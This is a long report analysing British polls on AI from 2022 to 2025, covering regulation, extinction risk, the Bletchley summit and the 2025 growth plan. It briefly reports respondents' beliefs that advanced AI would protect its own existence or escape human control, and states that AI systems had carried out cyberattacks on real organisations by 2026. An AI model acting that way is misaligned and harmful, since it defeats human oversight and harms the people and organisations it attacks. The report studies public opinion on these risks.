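This supports the government tracker's finding that people had become more pessimistic about jobs. Changes in who volunteered for the tracker can't explain a similar shift between two random samples. Neither comparison is perfect, since the institutes also changed panels, and the Ada Lovelace Institute calls its comparisons indicative rather than conclusive. Agreement between two independent surveys is still much stronger evidence than a single survey.

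People also became less willing to leave decisions to machines. When asked to weigh accuracy against explanation, 31% said in 2022 that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that this rose to 37% in 2024, when only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. NatCen's summary gives 31% for 2024, but that looks like the 2022 figure repeated by mistake. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes opinion on this question as little changed, which seems to understate a rise of 6 percentage points.

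### Experience of harm

The second survey also asked about four kinds of online harm. At least a few times, 61% of people had come across false information, 58% financial fraud or scams, 58% deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos), and 39% content promoting violence, abuse or hate. Overall, 67% had come across at least one of these a few times, and 39% had come across at least one many times.

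The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release on the survey, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), presents the 67% as evidence of widespread exposure to harms from AI. But the question was about harms that *may* have been AI-generated. For each of the four harms, at least 20% of people weren't sure whether AI had been involved, and others may have guessed wrongly. Scams and false stories were common online long before chatbots could produce them.

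"Experience" could also cover anything from losing savings to a scam that used a cloned voice to scrolling past a fake picture of the Pope. The 67% is best read as the share of people who believe they have encountered such material. It doesn't measure how many suffered a loss.

Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% had encountered deepfakes and 81% false information, but only 73 people of that age took part, so the margin of error is 8 or 9 points. Men reported more exposure than women. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that this may be partly because some women protect themselves by posting less or avoiding certain discussions online, in which case low exposure would reflect concern rather than safety. Among the public as a whole, 94% were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of harmful AI-generated content.

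### Did demand for laws rise by ten points?

In the best-known result from these surveys, 72% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022. Octavia Field Reid, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, used the findings to argue that the government's failure to legislate contrasted with "a growing desire for regulation". The 10-point rise measures growth in that desire only if the two figures are comparable.

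The difference is too large to be due to chance, and adding Northern Ireland could hardly have affected it. Kantar and NatCen both recruit their panels at random, so changing panels is less worrying than switching to volunteers would have been, although different people drop out of each panel.

The earlier questions are a more serious problem. In both years, people were asked about individual uses of AI before the question on laws. In 2022 everyone had just considered unlocking a phone with their face, and half had considered robotic vacuum cleaners. In 2024 everyone had just considered police surveillance, benefit claims, loan decisions and chatbots for people in distress. The 2024 list would make most people think more about the need for rules, even if their opinions hadn't changed since 2022.

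People in the second survey also seem to have selected more options in general. Respondents could choose any number of benefits for each use, so adding up the percentages gives the average number chosen. This rose from 2.2 to 2.4 for cancer detection and from 1.9 to 2.1 for welfare eligibility. The increase was between 7% and 11% for these two uses, as well as for loans and driverless cars, even though people did not rate AI as more beneficial overall. The average fell slightly for robotic care assistants.

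Demand for laws probably grew, but by less than ten points. If people were 7% to 11% more likely to tick any box, the share choosing laws would rise from 62% to between 66% and 69% without any new demand. That leaves a rise of 3 to 6 points, part of which may be due to the different list of uses. The same increase in ticking would explain most or all of the rise in the share who wanted a way to appeal against AI decisions (from 59% to 65%). This is a rough calculation, and some people may have ticked more boxes because they had thought harder about AI by 2024.

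The 2022 and 2024 figures on who should be most responsible for making sure AI is used safely are even less comparable. An independent regulator was chosen by 41% in 2022 and 58% in 2024. But in 2022 people could choose only two of the seven bodies listed, while in 2024 the shares for just four of the options add up to about 180%, so the institutes had almost certainly relaxed the limit. The same change would have raised the share choosing companies developing AI, which was also 58% in 2024.

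### What the answers show about particular laws

Even if the trend is real, the 72% figure does not measure support for any particular bill. The question was what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI, and in 2022 the option on laws covered both rules that "prohibit certain uses" and rules that guide all uses. Someone who wants a ban on police facial recognition and someone who wants a light code of conduct for banks could both choose that option, though they might well oppose each other's laws.

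The 28% who didn't tick it aren't necessarily opponents of regulation either. Some may already be comfortable with AI and still think it needs rules. Others may dislike it so much that no law would reassure them, but might still support the strictest law. The result does show that most people see law as a reason to trust AI more, which counts against the idea that the public sees regulation mainly as an obstacle. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, found that seeing law as a reason for trust was as common on the right as on the left.

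In the first survey, fewer than 54% of people chose approval by a government regulator, compared with 62% who chose laws and regulations from the same list. A Public First poll from March 2023, which the Ada Lovelace Institute cites, found 62% support for a new AI agency similar to the medicines regulator. Most people therefore seem to support a particular institution, but the majority is not always as large as it is for regulation in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about a regulator again in its December 2025 polling.

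People also care who makes the technology. In 2022, 66% were concerned about private companies producing AI to assess welfare claims, while 42% were concerned about universities doing so. In 2024, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing people's data with private companies to train AI, and half felt that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values. A law that only set technical standards for AI products might not relieve much of this concern.

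The second survey came closest to an actual policy when it asked how important it was for the government or independent regulators, and not just private companies, to have four powers:

- stopping the use of an AI product that causes harm
- monitoring the risks from AI systems
- developing safety standards
- obtaining safety information from developers

More than 75% said it was "very important" for them to have these powers, and few people had no view. When asked about the power to stop a product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public, 88% said it was important.

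This is better evidence of support for regulation than the 72%, because it concerns what public authorities should be able to do. The majority is also too large for slanted wording alone to explain. But the question was about a product already judged dangerous, and most people would presumably give the same answer about a toy or a medicine. The hard part of any such law is deciding who makes that judgement, on what evidence, and whether they can make it before release. The institutes didn't ask about any of these, or about what people would give up to have a dangerous product stopped.

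## Polls on human extinction and catastrophe from AI, 2022 to 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Senior figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed it, and it made headlines in Britain. YouGov then repeated questions about the end of humanity that it had first asked the public in 2016, interviewing 2,076 adults in Great Britain online on 31 May and 1 June (Field 2023, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*).

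### YouGov's list of possible causes

YouGov asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list that included nuclear war and an alien invasion. YouGov (2023) reports that 17% chose "robots/artificial intelligence", up from 7% in February 2022 and 5% in 2016. AI was far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). Nuclear war has come first each time, starting with 38% in 2016 (YouGov, *Brits agree with Donald Trump*).

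A 10-point rise in samples of this size can't be due to chance. YouGov added that AI was the only cause whose share had risen in 15 months, but that depends on the starting point. In January 2022, 43% of the 1,747 adults surveyed by YouGov (2022) chose nuclear war. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and when YouGov asked again, the figure had jumped to 61%. The 15 months evidently run from this later poll. The 55% who chose nuclear war in June 2023 was therefore 6 points lower than just after the invasion but 12 points higher than in January 2022. AI's rise is about the same from either starting point.

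Fear of AI grew, but the share of people who thought a human extinction event was likely in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11% in both 2022 and 2023. In January 2022, 57% called it very unlikely.

People can also pick a likely cause of extinction without expecting extinction. In January 2022, 23% said that humans would never die out, but YouGov still asked them what would be most likely to cause it. Only 14% of the whole sample answered "don't know" and 3% "other", so at least one person in twenty must have picked a listed cause despite thinking extinction would never happen. AI's 17% is best read as its place in a ranking of dangers.

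YouGov's other widely quoted result, from 2023, is that 64% wanted the government to prepare for threats from AI. Support had been 27% in 2016 and 43% in January 2022, when 33% were against and 24% didn't know, according to YouGov. In January 2022, YouGov asked whether the government "should or should not be developing realistic contingency plans" for threats including "Robots / artificial intelligence", and it describes the 2023 result in almost the same words. In 2023, about as many people wanted plans for AI as for volcanic eruptions and tsunamis (64%) and meteorites (62%), but far more wanted them for nuclear threats (88%), pandemics (87%) and climate change (82%).

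A contingency plan is a very mild proposal. It requires nothing of respondents and restricts no company, and the question already describes AI as a threat. People can also want a plan for a danger without believing it could kill everyone. In January 2022, 72% wanted a plan for the bees dying out, although only 16% put it among the most likely causes of human extinction. Some of the 64% may have been thinking of job losses or a computer failure.

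### Naming a danger without a list

Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024 (Elsey and Moss, 2024, *British public perception of existential risks*). It recruited them through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. Without giving them a list to choose from, it asked them to write down the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. Rethink Priorities also posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers worry about AI.

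The researchers used a language model to sort the answers into categories, then checked the sorting by hand. They weighted the results by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 election. They estimate that 9% of British adults would name AI or robots. The most common answers were climate change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). More people also named asteroids, solar flares and other cosmic events (25%) than AI, although the 100-year limit ought to have favoured AI over an asteroid. Answers that mentioned only "technology" went into a separate category, so the 9% may slightly understate how many had AI in mind.

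AI was unusual in being mentioned much less often when respondents had no list to choose from. Elsey and Moss's respondents named climate change, pandemics and cosmic events more often than YouGov's respondents chose them, partly because 1,302 of the 1,452 wrote down exactly three causes, whereas YouGov's chose about two on average. Even so, the share who named AI was about half of YouGov's 17%.

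Elsey and Moss suggest two possible reasons. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it on a list, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. Embarrassment seems the weaker explanation, because the online form was anonymous. Timing could also have mattered, because YouGov conducted its interviews in the week of the extinction statement, and Rethink Priorities conducted its own more than a year later.

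The figure is far higher when a poll asks directly about AI. On 4 December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults how concerned they were that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. YouGov reports that 75% were concerned (29% very and 45% somewhat, with the difference due to rounding) and 20% were not very or not at all concerned. The poll was mainly about whether people use and trust AI, and YouGov presented the results as advice for businesses that want to win customers' trust.

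### Probabilities and time frames

British pollsters have seldom asked for a probability, but Public First did in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023), which also found 62% support for a new AI regulator, asked 2,003 UK adults how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Of those who gave an opinion, around half put the chance below 1 in 100, while 27% put it at 1 in 10 or more. That 27% is 21% of the whole sample, which implies that a little over a fifth of respondents gave no opinion.

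Public First also found that 49% of people were worried about AI over the next fifty years and 46% were not, while 83% were worried about a major international war and 77% about climate change. When asked which dangers posed a real risk of a breakdown in human civilisation within that time, 20% chose AI, the lowest share for any danger listed.

Among those who thought extinction highly unlikely, 61% thought something else was more likely to destroy civilisation first. Only 12% said that advanced AI would not arrive within a hundred years.

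Public First ran another poll in 2024, shortly before the general election campaign, with a sample of over 2,000 UK adults, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024). Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, found that 24% saw a greater than 10% chance of a superintelligence causing human extinction in the next 100 years. This does not show a rise from the earlier 21%, because the earlier question concerned "advanced AI" and the earlier figure included people who answered exactly 10%. The 3-point gap is also barely larger than chance could produce.

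The 2024 survey included the same question about other dangers. About 34% of respondents saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction from climate change, compared with 24% for AI and about 14% for an asteroid. Astronomers put the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity this century at a tiny fraction of 1%. Many people evidently use "more than 10%" to mean something like "it could happen", and the same must be true of some of the 24% who gave that answer for AI.

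In January 2022 YouGov asked how long it would take for humans to die out from any cause, and 3% said less than 100 years. This is consistent with Public First's results, because someone who sees a one in ten chance of extinction this century still expects humans to survive it, and would naturally give YouGov a later date.

### How 9%, 17% and 75% can all be true

The table puts the main results in order of size.

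| When | What people had to do | Period | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Write down three likely causes of extinction | 100 years | 9% named it |
| June 2023 | Choose up to three causes of extinction from a list | No limit | 17% chose it |
| March 2023 | Say which dangers could really break down civilisation | 50 years | 20% chose it |
| March 2023 | Estimate the chance of extinction from advanced AI | 100 years | 21% said 10% or more |
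| Spring 2024 | Estimate the chance of extinction from superintelligence | 100 years | 24% said more than 10% |
| March 2023 | Say whether it worried them | 50 years | 49% worried |
| June 2023 | Say whether the government should have a plan for it | No limit | 64% said yes |
| December 2025 | Say how concerned they were about a threat to humanity | "Eventually" | 75% concerned |

The difference between 9% and 17% is mostly due to memory. People who aren't given a list tend to write down the dangers they have heard about for decades.

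The limit of three choices explains part of the gap between 17% and 75%, as it did in the government tracker's question on risks. But YouGov's respondents chose only about two causes on average, so the limit can't have stopped many of them from choosing AI. People also tend to tick just a few items on any list, even when more apply. Dupont (2023) gives an example in a later report for Public First. When people were asked to select all the technologies they thought likely to be invented in the next 30 years, 43% selected a computer program as intelligent as a human. When Public First asked directly in another poll whether this was likely, 72% said it was.

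Most of the remaining difference between poll results comes from whether the question was about concern or expectation. People can be worried about something they think is unlikely if it would be bad enough. Public First's March 2023 survey is the clearest evidence, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Of those respondents, 49% were worried about AI, but only 21% put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. At least 28% were therefore worried about AI but put the chance of extinction below 10% or gave no figure.

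Someone might think that nuclear war, climate change and a new pandemic are the most likely ways for humanity to end, and give AI a 2% chance of ending it this century. She would not write AI down when asked for three causes or choose it from YouGov's list, and she would call extinction in her lifetime unlikely. But a 2% chance of everyone dying is still a lot to be concerned about, so she could honestly put herself among the 75% without contradicting her other answers.

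The 75% also covers more than extinction. A "threat to humanity" could mean mass unemployment, the end of democracy or a slow loss of control to machines, and "eventually" sets no deadline. Some of the gap may reflect a real change in opinion, since the 75% was recorded more than two years after the 17%, but the questions are too different to tell how much.

### Evidence that the worry is real

In January 2022 only 15% of respondents wanted a contingency plan for an alien invasion and 20% for a religious apocalypse, so people were not simply saying yes to every danger the pollster mentioned. Support for a plan on AI then rose by about 20 points in little more than a year, while support for plans on meteorites, volcanoes, pandemics and climate change rose by 5 points or less. A general habit of agreeing can't explain why support rose so much more for AI.

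The extinction statement can't have created the worry by itself either, because a fifth of Public First's respondents already saw AI as a real risk to civilisation in March 2023. The 9% in the Rethink Priorities survey named AI as one of their three answers without being prompted, though they could have named any danger.

People can also give reasons for their concern. For his report, Dupont had Public First ask how safe or dangerous it would be to develop AI at least as intelligent as a human, and 70% said it would be dangerous. When they explained why in their own words, they were much more likely to mention the dangers of greater intelligence than to mention unemployment or unfairness. Many thought such an AI would protect its own existence, regard humans as a threat or escape human control. These are rough versions of arguments that AI researchers make, so they have substance even though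 the people who gave them weren't experts.

### Evidence that the answers are thin

Several of the same respondents mentioned the *Terminator* films, which suggests that some people were recalling a story rather than judging a risk, though they could still be right. When Public First asked about other technologies, only 17% thought a time machine was possible, but respondents still recognised that one could be dangerous. People can call a machine dangerous without expecting it to exist, so the 70% doesn't show that people expect harm from AI. However, 65% did think there could be an AI much smarter than humans.

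Many people also say they are concerned about very unlikely events when pollsters ask about them. In a YouGov poll of Americans in April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and 25% were concerned about an alien invasion doing so. About one in ten were concerned about all nine causes that YouGov listed. If British people answer similarly, a fair share of the 75% would be concerned about almost any catastrophe a pollster described.

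Dupont also asked the British public about the Center for AI Safety's statement, and 48% agreed with it while 12% disagreed. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the 48%, as may the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which nearly everyone already fears. Neither effect is likely to explain the whole four-to-one lead. But 40% took neither side, a large share for a question about human extinction.

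Even those who do worry seem to give the subject little thought from day to day. When Public First asked people to choose from a list three issues on which politicians should do more, 4% chose regulating new technologies such as AI, compared with 50% for NHS waiting lists. In autumn 2023, only 18% said that their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper from the Seismic Foundation, suggests that the danger of extinction does little to move people to act. In its test of campaign messages on 1,063 respondents, existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, and the effects of AI on jobs and children performed best.

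Even a little new information can also shift opinions on extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. The three experiments involved over 10,000 people in the United States and the UK, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. If a few headlines can change people's answers, YouGov's June 2023 figures probably partly reflect that week's news.

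The lifetime question adds only weak evidence that the answers do not reflect firm beliefs. The share of people who expected to witness an extinction event did not rise, as it should have if people had come to see AI as a new way for humanity to end. But fear of nuclear war was easing over the same months, which could have cancelled out the effect. Someone who raised their estimate from 1% to 3% would also still have answered "very unlikely".

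People who aren't worried about AI hold their opinions no more firmly than those who are. Dupont asked people who gave advanced AI a low danger score why they had done so, and the most common response was that they weren't sure or that it was a gut feeling. Many others said that humans could simply switch a dangerous AI off. Dupont thought public alarm could rise very quickly once AI's dangers became more concrete.

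Most of the 75% are probably sincerely uneasy but have not thought much about it, and express their unease only when asked. A smaller group takes the danger more seriously. The 21% and 24% who put the chance of extinction at around one in ten or higher are a rough guide to its size, though the asteroid answers suggest that even those figures are somewhat too high. The 29% who told YouGov they were very concerned may largely be the same kind of people, but no poll has tested this.

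### The trend before 2026

By the end of 2025 there was good evidence that fear of AI had jumped between early 2022 and mid-2023, but little evidence of how it changed afterwards. YouGov's questions from 2016, 2022 and 2023 are the best measure of the jump, because the answer options and format hardly changed. They don't show how much of it was due to ChatGPT, which came out between the last two polls, and how much to the extinction statement and its publicity.

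After that, the questions differ too much to show a trend. Public First's two probability questions suggest little change between March 2023 and spring 2024. Rethink Priorities' 9% has no earlier British equivalent, but Elsey and Moss note that the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, had found similar shares in the United States (7%) and the Netherlands (11%) with the same kind of question. YouGov published its 75% without an earlier result for comparison. That figure is not comparable with the 49% who were worried in March 2023, because Public First had asked about the next fifty years, alongside wars and terrorism, while YouGov asked about any threat that AI might eventually pose.

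All of these polls also took place when people had only read about an AI catastrophe or seen one in films. Pollsters asked about the subject again in September 2026, after AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real organisations.

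## The Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit of November 2023

About a week after the extinction statement of May 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety. Around 100 ministers, scientists, company representatives and campaigners met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs a week later that 28 countries, including China, and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety. In her statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), she added that participants had agreed to government-led testing of frontier models before release. The companies' commitments were voluntary. Britain was to turn its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to lead an international report on the science.

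### What people thought about AI in summit week

YouGov published a poll that week asking what people first thought of when AI came up. Half the public thought of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society, and 18% thought of the risk to humanity's survival. The answers to this and every other question in the survey had hardly changed since May. The extinction statement came out on 30 May, so the earlier poll almost certainly preceded it. Neither the statement nor the publicity before the summit seems to have changed what people associate with AI.

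The first thing people think of isn't necessarily what they fear most. A call centre worker, for example, may think of her job first and still take the danger of a catastrophe seriously. More people were pessimistic about AI's impact (35%) than optimistic (16%), and another 35% were neutral.

Only 18% of people thought the companies developing AI would do so responsibly, and 14% were confident that current and future British governments could regulate it effectively. Conservative voters (17%) were only slightly more confident in governments than Labour voters (13%), although their party was in power. Even among the people most optimistic about AI, 58% doubted that governments could regulate it. In the same group, 50% trusted the companies to be responsible and 45% did not.

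Savanta's poll of 2,060 people, published in PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit*, found more trust in the government: 38% trusted it to develop policies against the risks of AI and 51% did not. The gap between 38% and 14% probably comes from the wording of the questions. A person could trust ministers to write sensible policies but doubt that they could make companies based in California follow them.

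The two polls also differ on whether optimists outnumbered pessimists. Savanta found that 39% expected AI to have a positive impact on British society and the economy and 24% a negative one, almost the reverse of YouGov's result. Savanta's mention of the economy may have made people think of growth, and the two companies use different panels of volunteers. A third survey, by Deltapoll for the government in October, was closer to YouGov's. In the UK, people who thought AI had more risks than benefits outnumbered those who thought the opposite.

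### Hosting the summit and inviting China

Savanta also asked whether it was important for the UK to host the summit, and 76% said it was, while 15% said it was not. This is the closest thing to a poll from the time on whether Britain should lead on AI safety. It was easy to say yes, because hosting a two-day meeting required nothing of respondents.

Sunak's decision to invite China was more controversial, especially in his own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to reconsider and stressed the need to work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Donelan defended the invitation by saying that nobody could have a serious conversation about AI without the country that ranked second in the world. The public seems to have agreed with her. In Savanta's poll, 73% thought it was important for China to attend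 and 14% thought it was not.

Savanta asked the same question about six other countries, and the results suggest that people wanted almost every country to attend. Support was 78% for the United States and 63% for Brazil, the lowest. Respondents did not hear Truss's argument before answering, and it might have changed some minds. Still, so few people opposed China's presence that the row in Parliament doesn't appear to have reflected a similar division among voters.

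Pollsters do not seem to have published anything on how many people had heard of the summit or how well they thought Sunak had handled it. Some of the 76% who called the summit important may have learned of it from Savanta's question. The Institute for Government, a think tank, judged that Sunak would be happy with a "relatively optimistic public narrative", but it was commenting on how the event had gone, not measuring public opinion.

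### Testing, a global watchdog and a ban

Just before the summit, the CDEI commissioned a survey, separate from its tracker, on testing the most powerful models. Deltapoll interviewed 1,090 UK adults online between 9 and 13 October, along with similar numbers in eight other countries. The CDEI published the results on 27 October in *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. On 18 and 19 October, YouGov asked about stricter measures in a poll for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The table shows British support for the main proposals in the CDEI survey and ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023).

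| Proposal | Poll for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A global watchdog to regulate AI | ControlAI | 78% |
| Independent experts should test powerful AI | CDEI | 76% |
| Companies should have to register large training runs | ControlAI | 74% |
| Government power to prohibit the release of a model | ControlAI | 70% |
| A government-backed institute to test powerful AI | CDEI | 62% |
| A treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI | ControlAI | 60% |
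| Slowing the growth of AI's capabilities | ControlAI | 57% |

Both organisations had an interest in the results, since the government was about to set up a testing institute and ControlAI wanted a ban. Organisations that commission polls usually help to design them. Such polls can still be accurate, but respondents to these two did not have to weigh safety against anything they might lose.

Asked whether companies should have to register large training runs (the long computations that produce AI models), 74% agreed, 8% disagreed and 18% didn't know. ControlAI took this as a sign of firm support, but the technical nature of the proposal is a reason for caution. In YouGov's summit-week poll, about half the public said they had little or no understanding of AI or the issues around it, so many of the 74% were probably endorsing the general idea that someone should oversee these companies.

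Among the same respondents, 76% supported independent testing and 62% supported a government-backed institute, so some who wanted testing evidently didn't want the government to be behind it, or weren't sure. This fits the low confidence in regulation that YouGov found. Yet 70% in ControlAI's poll wanted the government to be able to prohibit a model's release. People seem willing to give ministers this power without much faith that they would use it well, perhaps because they trusted the companies no more. Only 12% in the same poll trusted technology chief executives to make decisions about AI in the public interest.

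### The People's Panel on AI

Most people who answer a poll about AI haven't spent long thinking about it. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, tried a different approach with the People's Panel on AI. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits citizens' panels by lottery, selected the panel's eleven members to roughly reflect the population.

The summit was closed to the public, so the panel followed it from outside and went to the AI Fringe, a separate programme of events that same week. The Fringe covered AI's effects more widely and included groups that the summit had left out. Panel members listened to speakers, questioned them, and discussed what they had heard with the help of professional facilitators. At the end of the week they agreed on recommendations, which included:

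- a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members
- a British system of governance that puts citizens at the centre of decisions
- training and support for workers whose jobs AI changes
- more effort to raise public awareness of AI

A poll measures what the public thinks now, with whatever information people already have, while a panel shows what a few people conclude after time to learn and argue. Panel members can ask what a question means, hear the case against their first reaction and explain their reasons, which people answering an online poll cannot do.

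But eleven people are too few to be statistically representative of a population. If 60% of the public held some view, there would be about a one in four chance that most members of a randomly chosen group of eleven didn't hold it. A view held by one person in ten would be missing from nearly a third of such groups. The panel's members also had to give up several days, so they were probably keener than average on public participation, which makes their call for a larger role for citizens less surprising.

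The choice of speakers may also have influenced the panel's recommendations. Connected by Data was among the summit's leading critics, and the Fringe existed partly to discuss what the summit had left out. A panel that had spent the week with the government's bioweapons experts might have made different recommendations. The recommendation for a global body has better support than the others, because 78% of people in ControlAI's poll, who had not attended the events, wanted something similar.

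### Did the summit worry about the wrong risks?

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Sunak that called the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and Amnesty International and Mozilla also signed it. The signatories complained that the summit was a closed event about remote risks, dominated by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, describes the present harms that concerned them, such as algorithms that fire workers, unfair profiling of loan applicants, and biometric surveillance.

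The organisers had deliberately kept the agenda narrow. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, named two priorities, misuse (such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks) and loss of control over advanced systems. The government said it did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or mass automation, but thought existing international bodies and national policies could deal with them better. It also wanted a small meeting to allow focused discussion, and held other events beforehand to gather wider views.

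In a speech on 26 October, reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, Sunak also said that people didn't need to lose sleep over existential risk at that point, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised. Donelan added that no other international discussions had done in-depth work solely on frontier AI. A critique in AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* countered that plenty of well-resourced organisations already worked on catastrophic risks, often with links to technology companies. Both claims could be true, since Donelan was referring to governments and the critique to research groups.

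The complaint about exclusion was partly fair. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees included the AI Now Institute, which signed the letter, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. PoliticsHome counted 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from the technology industry. But many of the 46 were universities and research institutes, which can't represent workers as a union can.

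Polling on people's day-to-day worries supports the unions. In YouGov's poll, 50% chose everyday effects and 18% chose survival, and jobs had been the most frequently chosen risk in the government's August tracker. Savanta found that 70% were concerned about employment prospects. Its poll also supports the complaint about company influence, since 55% thought large technology companies had too much say over AI policy and only 8% thought they had too little. Dupont's October research for Public First found that people rated deepfakes the most likely of the AI risks it listed, and that deepfakes were the only listed risk most people had heard concerns about.

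The government's choice had more public support than those figures suggest. When Dupont asked which risk would be most dangerous if it happened, new bioweapons came first. In nearly all the countries Deltapoll surveyed, more than half of respondents were worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and humans losing control. The largest worry in Savanta's poll, crime and online safety (73%), is ambiguous because it could refer to scams today or a major attack in future.

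Savanta came closest to asking the public what the summit should cover. It asked which of the six kinds of harm in the government's white paper was most important to discuss with other countries there. National security came top with 31%, ahead of human rights, safety, fairness, privacy and societal wellbeing. That is well short of a majority, but it fits the government's argument that an international meeting should concentrate on dangers that cross borders. The unions were probably right about what people worry about most often, but that doesn't mean the public wanted the summit to focus on those worries. When Savanta asked whether the government should focus on AI's opportunities or its risks, 46% said both equally, 25% said opportunities and 18% said risks.

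### Did opinion move afterwards?

The YouGov and Savanta results came out as the summit was beginning, so they could not measure public reaction to it. The CDEI published the third wave of its tracker after the summit, but Savanta had done the interviews in August, so that wave could not measure the reaction either.

A better test is to compare surveys from before the summit with surveys from the following year. The tracker's results on healthcare and jobs changed little between August 2023 and summer 2024, as did Public First's on the chance of extinction. A large and lasting effect would probably have shown up in these results. They could easily have missed a smaller effect, or a burst of concern that faded within weeks, because nobody appears to have asked the public the same questions just before and just after the summit. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications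 for governance* (2025) argues that policymakers need better ways to follow the public's changing views, and this apparent gap in the polling illustrates the need.

The public wanted AI regulated both before and after the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a research review published for the summit, found that people consistently believed AI needed regulation. Fifteen months later, Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition* (2025) reported that most people thought regulation was moving too slowly. They doubted that countries would cooperate on AI, but wanted Britain to take a leading role.

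## The AI growth plan and the choice between speed and safety

In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote its 50 recommendations, and Starmer promised to act on all of them. They included a twentyfold increase in publicly owned computing power by 2030 and "AI Growth Zones", where developers could get planning permission for data centres more quickly.

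Starmer's case for the plan was mainly economic. He argued that AI would make workers more productive and improve public services, and that Britain would fall behind if it hesitated. Safety was less prominent than it had been at Bletchley. Clifford called Britain's approach to regulation, which relied on existing regulators and aimed to encourage innovation, "a source of strength". UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* contrasts that phrase with the binding rules Labour had promised in its manifesto seven months earlier.

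A plan to spread AI through workplaces and hospitals can only work if people use AI or at least tolerate it, whereas a summit can succeed without public attention. Pollsters therefore began to ask more often about trust, jobs and how much risk people would accept for the sake of growth.

### The Tony Blair Institute's survey

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, supports the plan and wants Britain to adopt AI faster. Its survey with Ipsos was one of the largest of these surveys, covering 3,727 UK adults between 30 May and 4 June 2025. Ipsos used its probability panel and gave devices and data to members without internet access, so the survey included people who would not join an ordinary online panel.

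In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), 39% saw AI as more of a risk to the economy, 20% saw it as more of an opportunity, and 41% took neither view. 59% saw AI as a risk to national security. People were less negative about AI's effect on their own lives. Among those aged 45 to 54, for example, 29% saw AI mainly as a personal risk and 27% mainly as an opportunity.

Nearly half of adults had not used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) in the past year, either at home or at work. 23% of workers used it for their jobs every week, and 19% of adults used it regularly outside work. When asked what stopped them from using it, 38% cited a lack of trust in what it produced, 32% cited privacy and 28% cited ethics. Only 3% said they had no access to the tools.

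The 38% figure is for lack of trust in AI content, although the Tony Blair Institute's summary describes it as a lack of trust in AI. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a fact might choose that answer and still be quite happy for the government to build data centres. Someone else could trust every answer a chatbot gives but expect AI to put her out of work. The figure is some evidence of why people don't use chatbots, but much weaker evidence of whether they support the growth plan.

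People's comfort with AI also depended heavily on its use, as it had in the Ada Lovelace Institute's surveys. Ipsos found that 40% were comfortable with AI that tailors training to each worker, but only 17% with AI that monitors workers' performance.

### Is distrust an obstacle or a warning?

The Institute believes the government will struggle to carry out the plan unless it wins more trust. It points to genetically modified crops, which sell little in many countries because the public dislikes them, and to Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident. In its view, public fear can also do harm by depriving a country of a useful technology.

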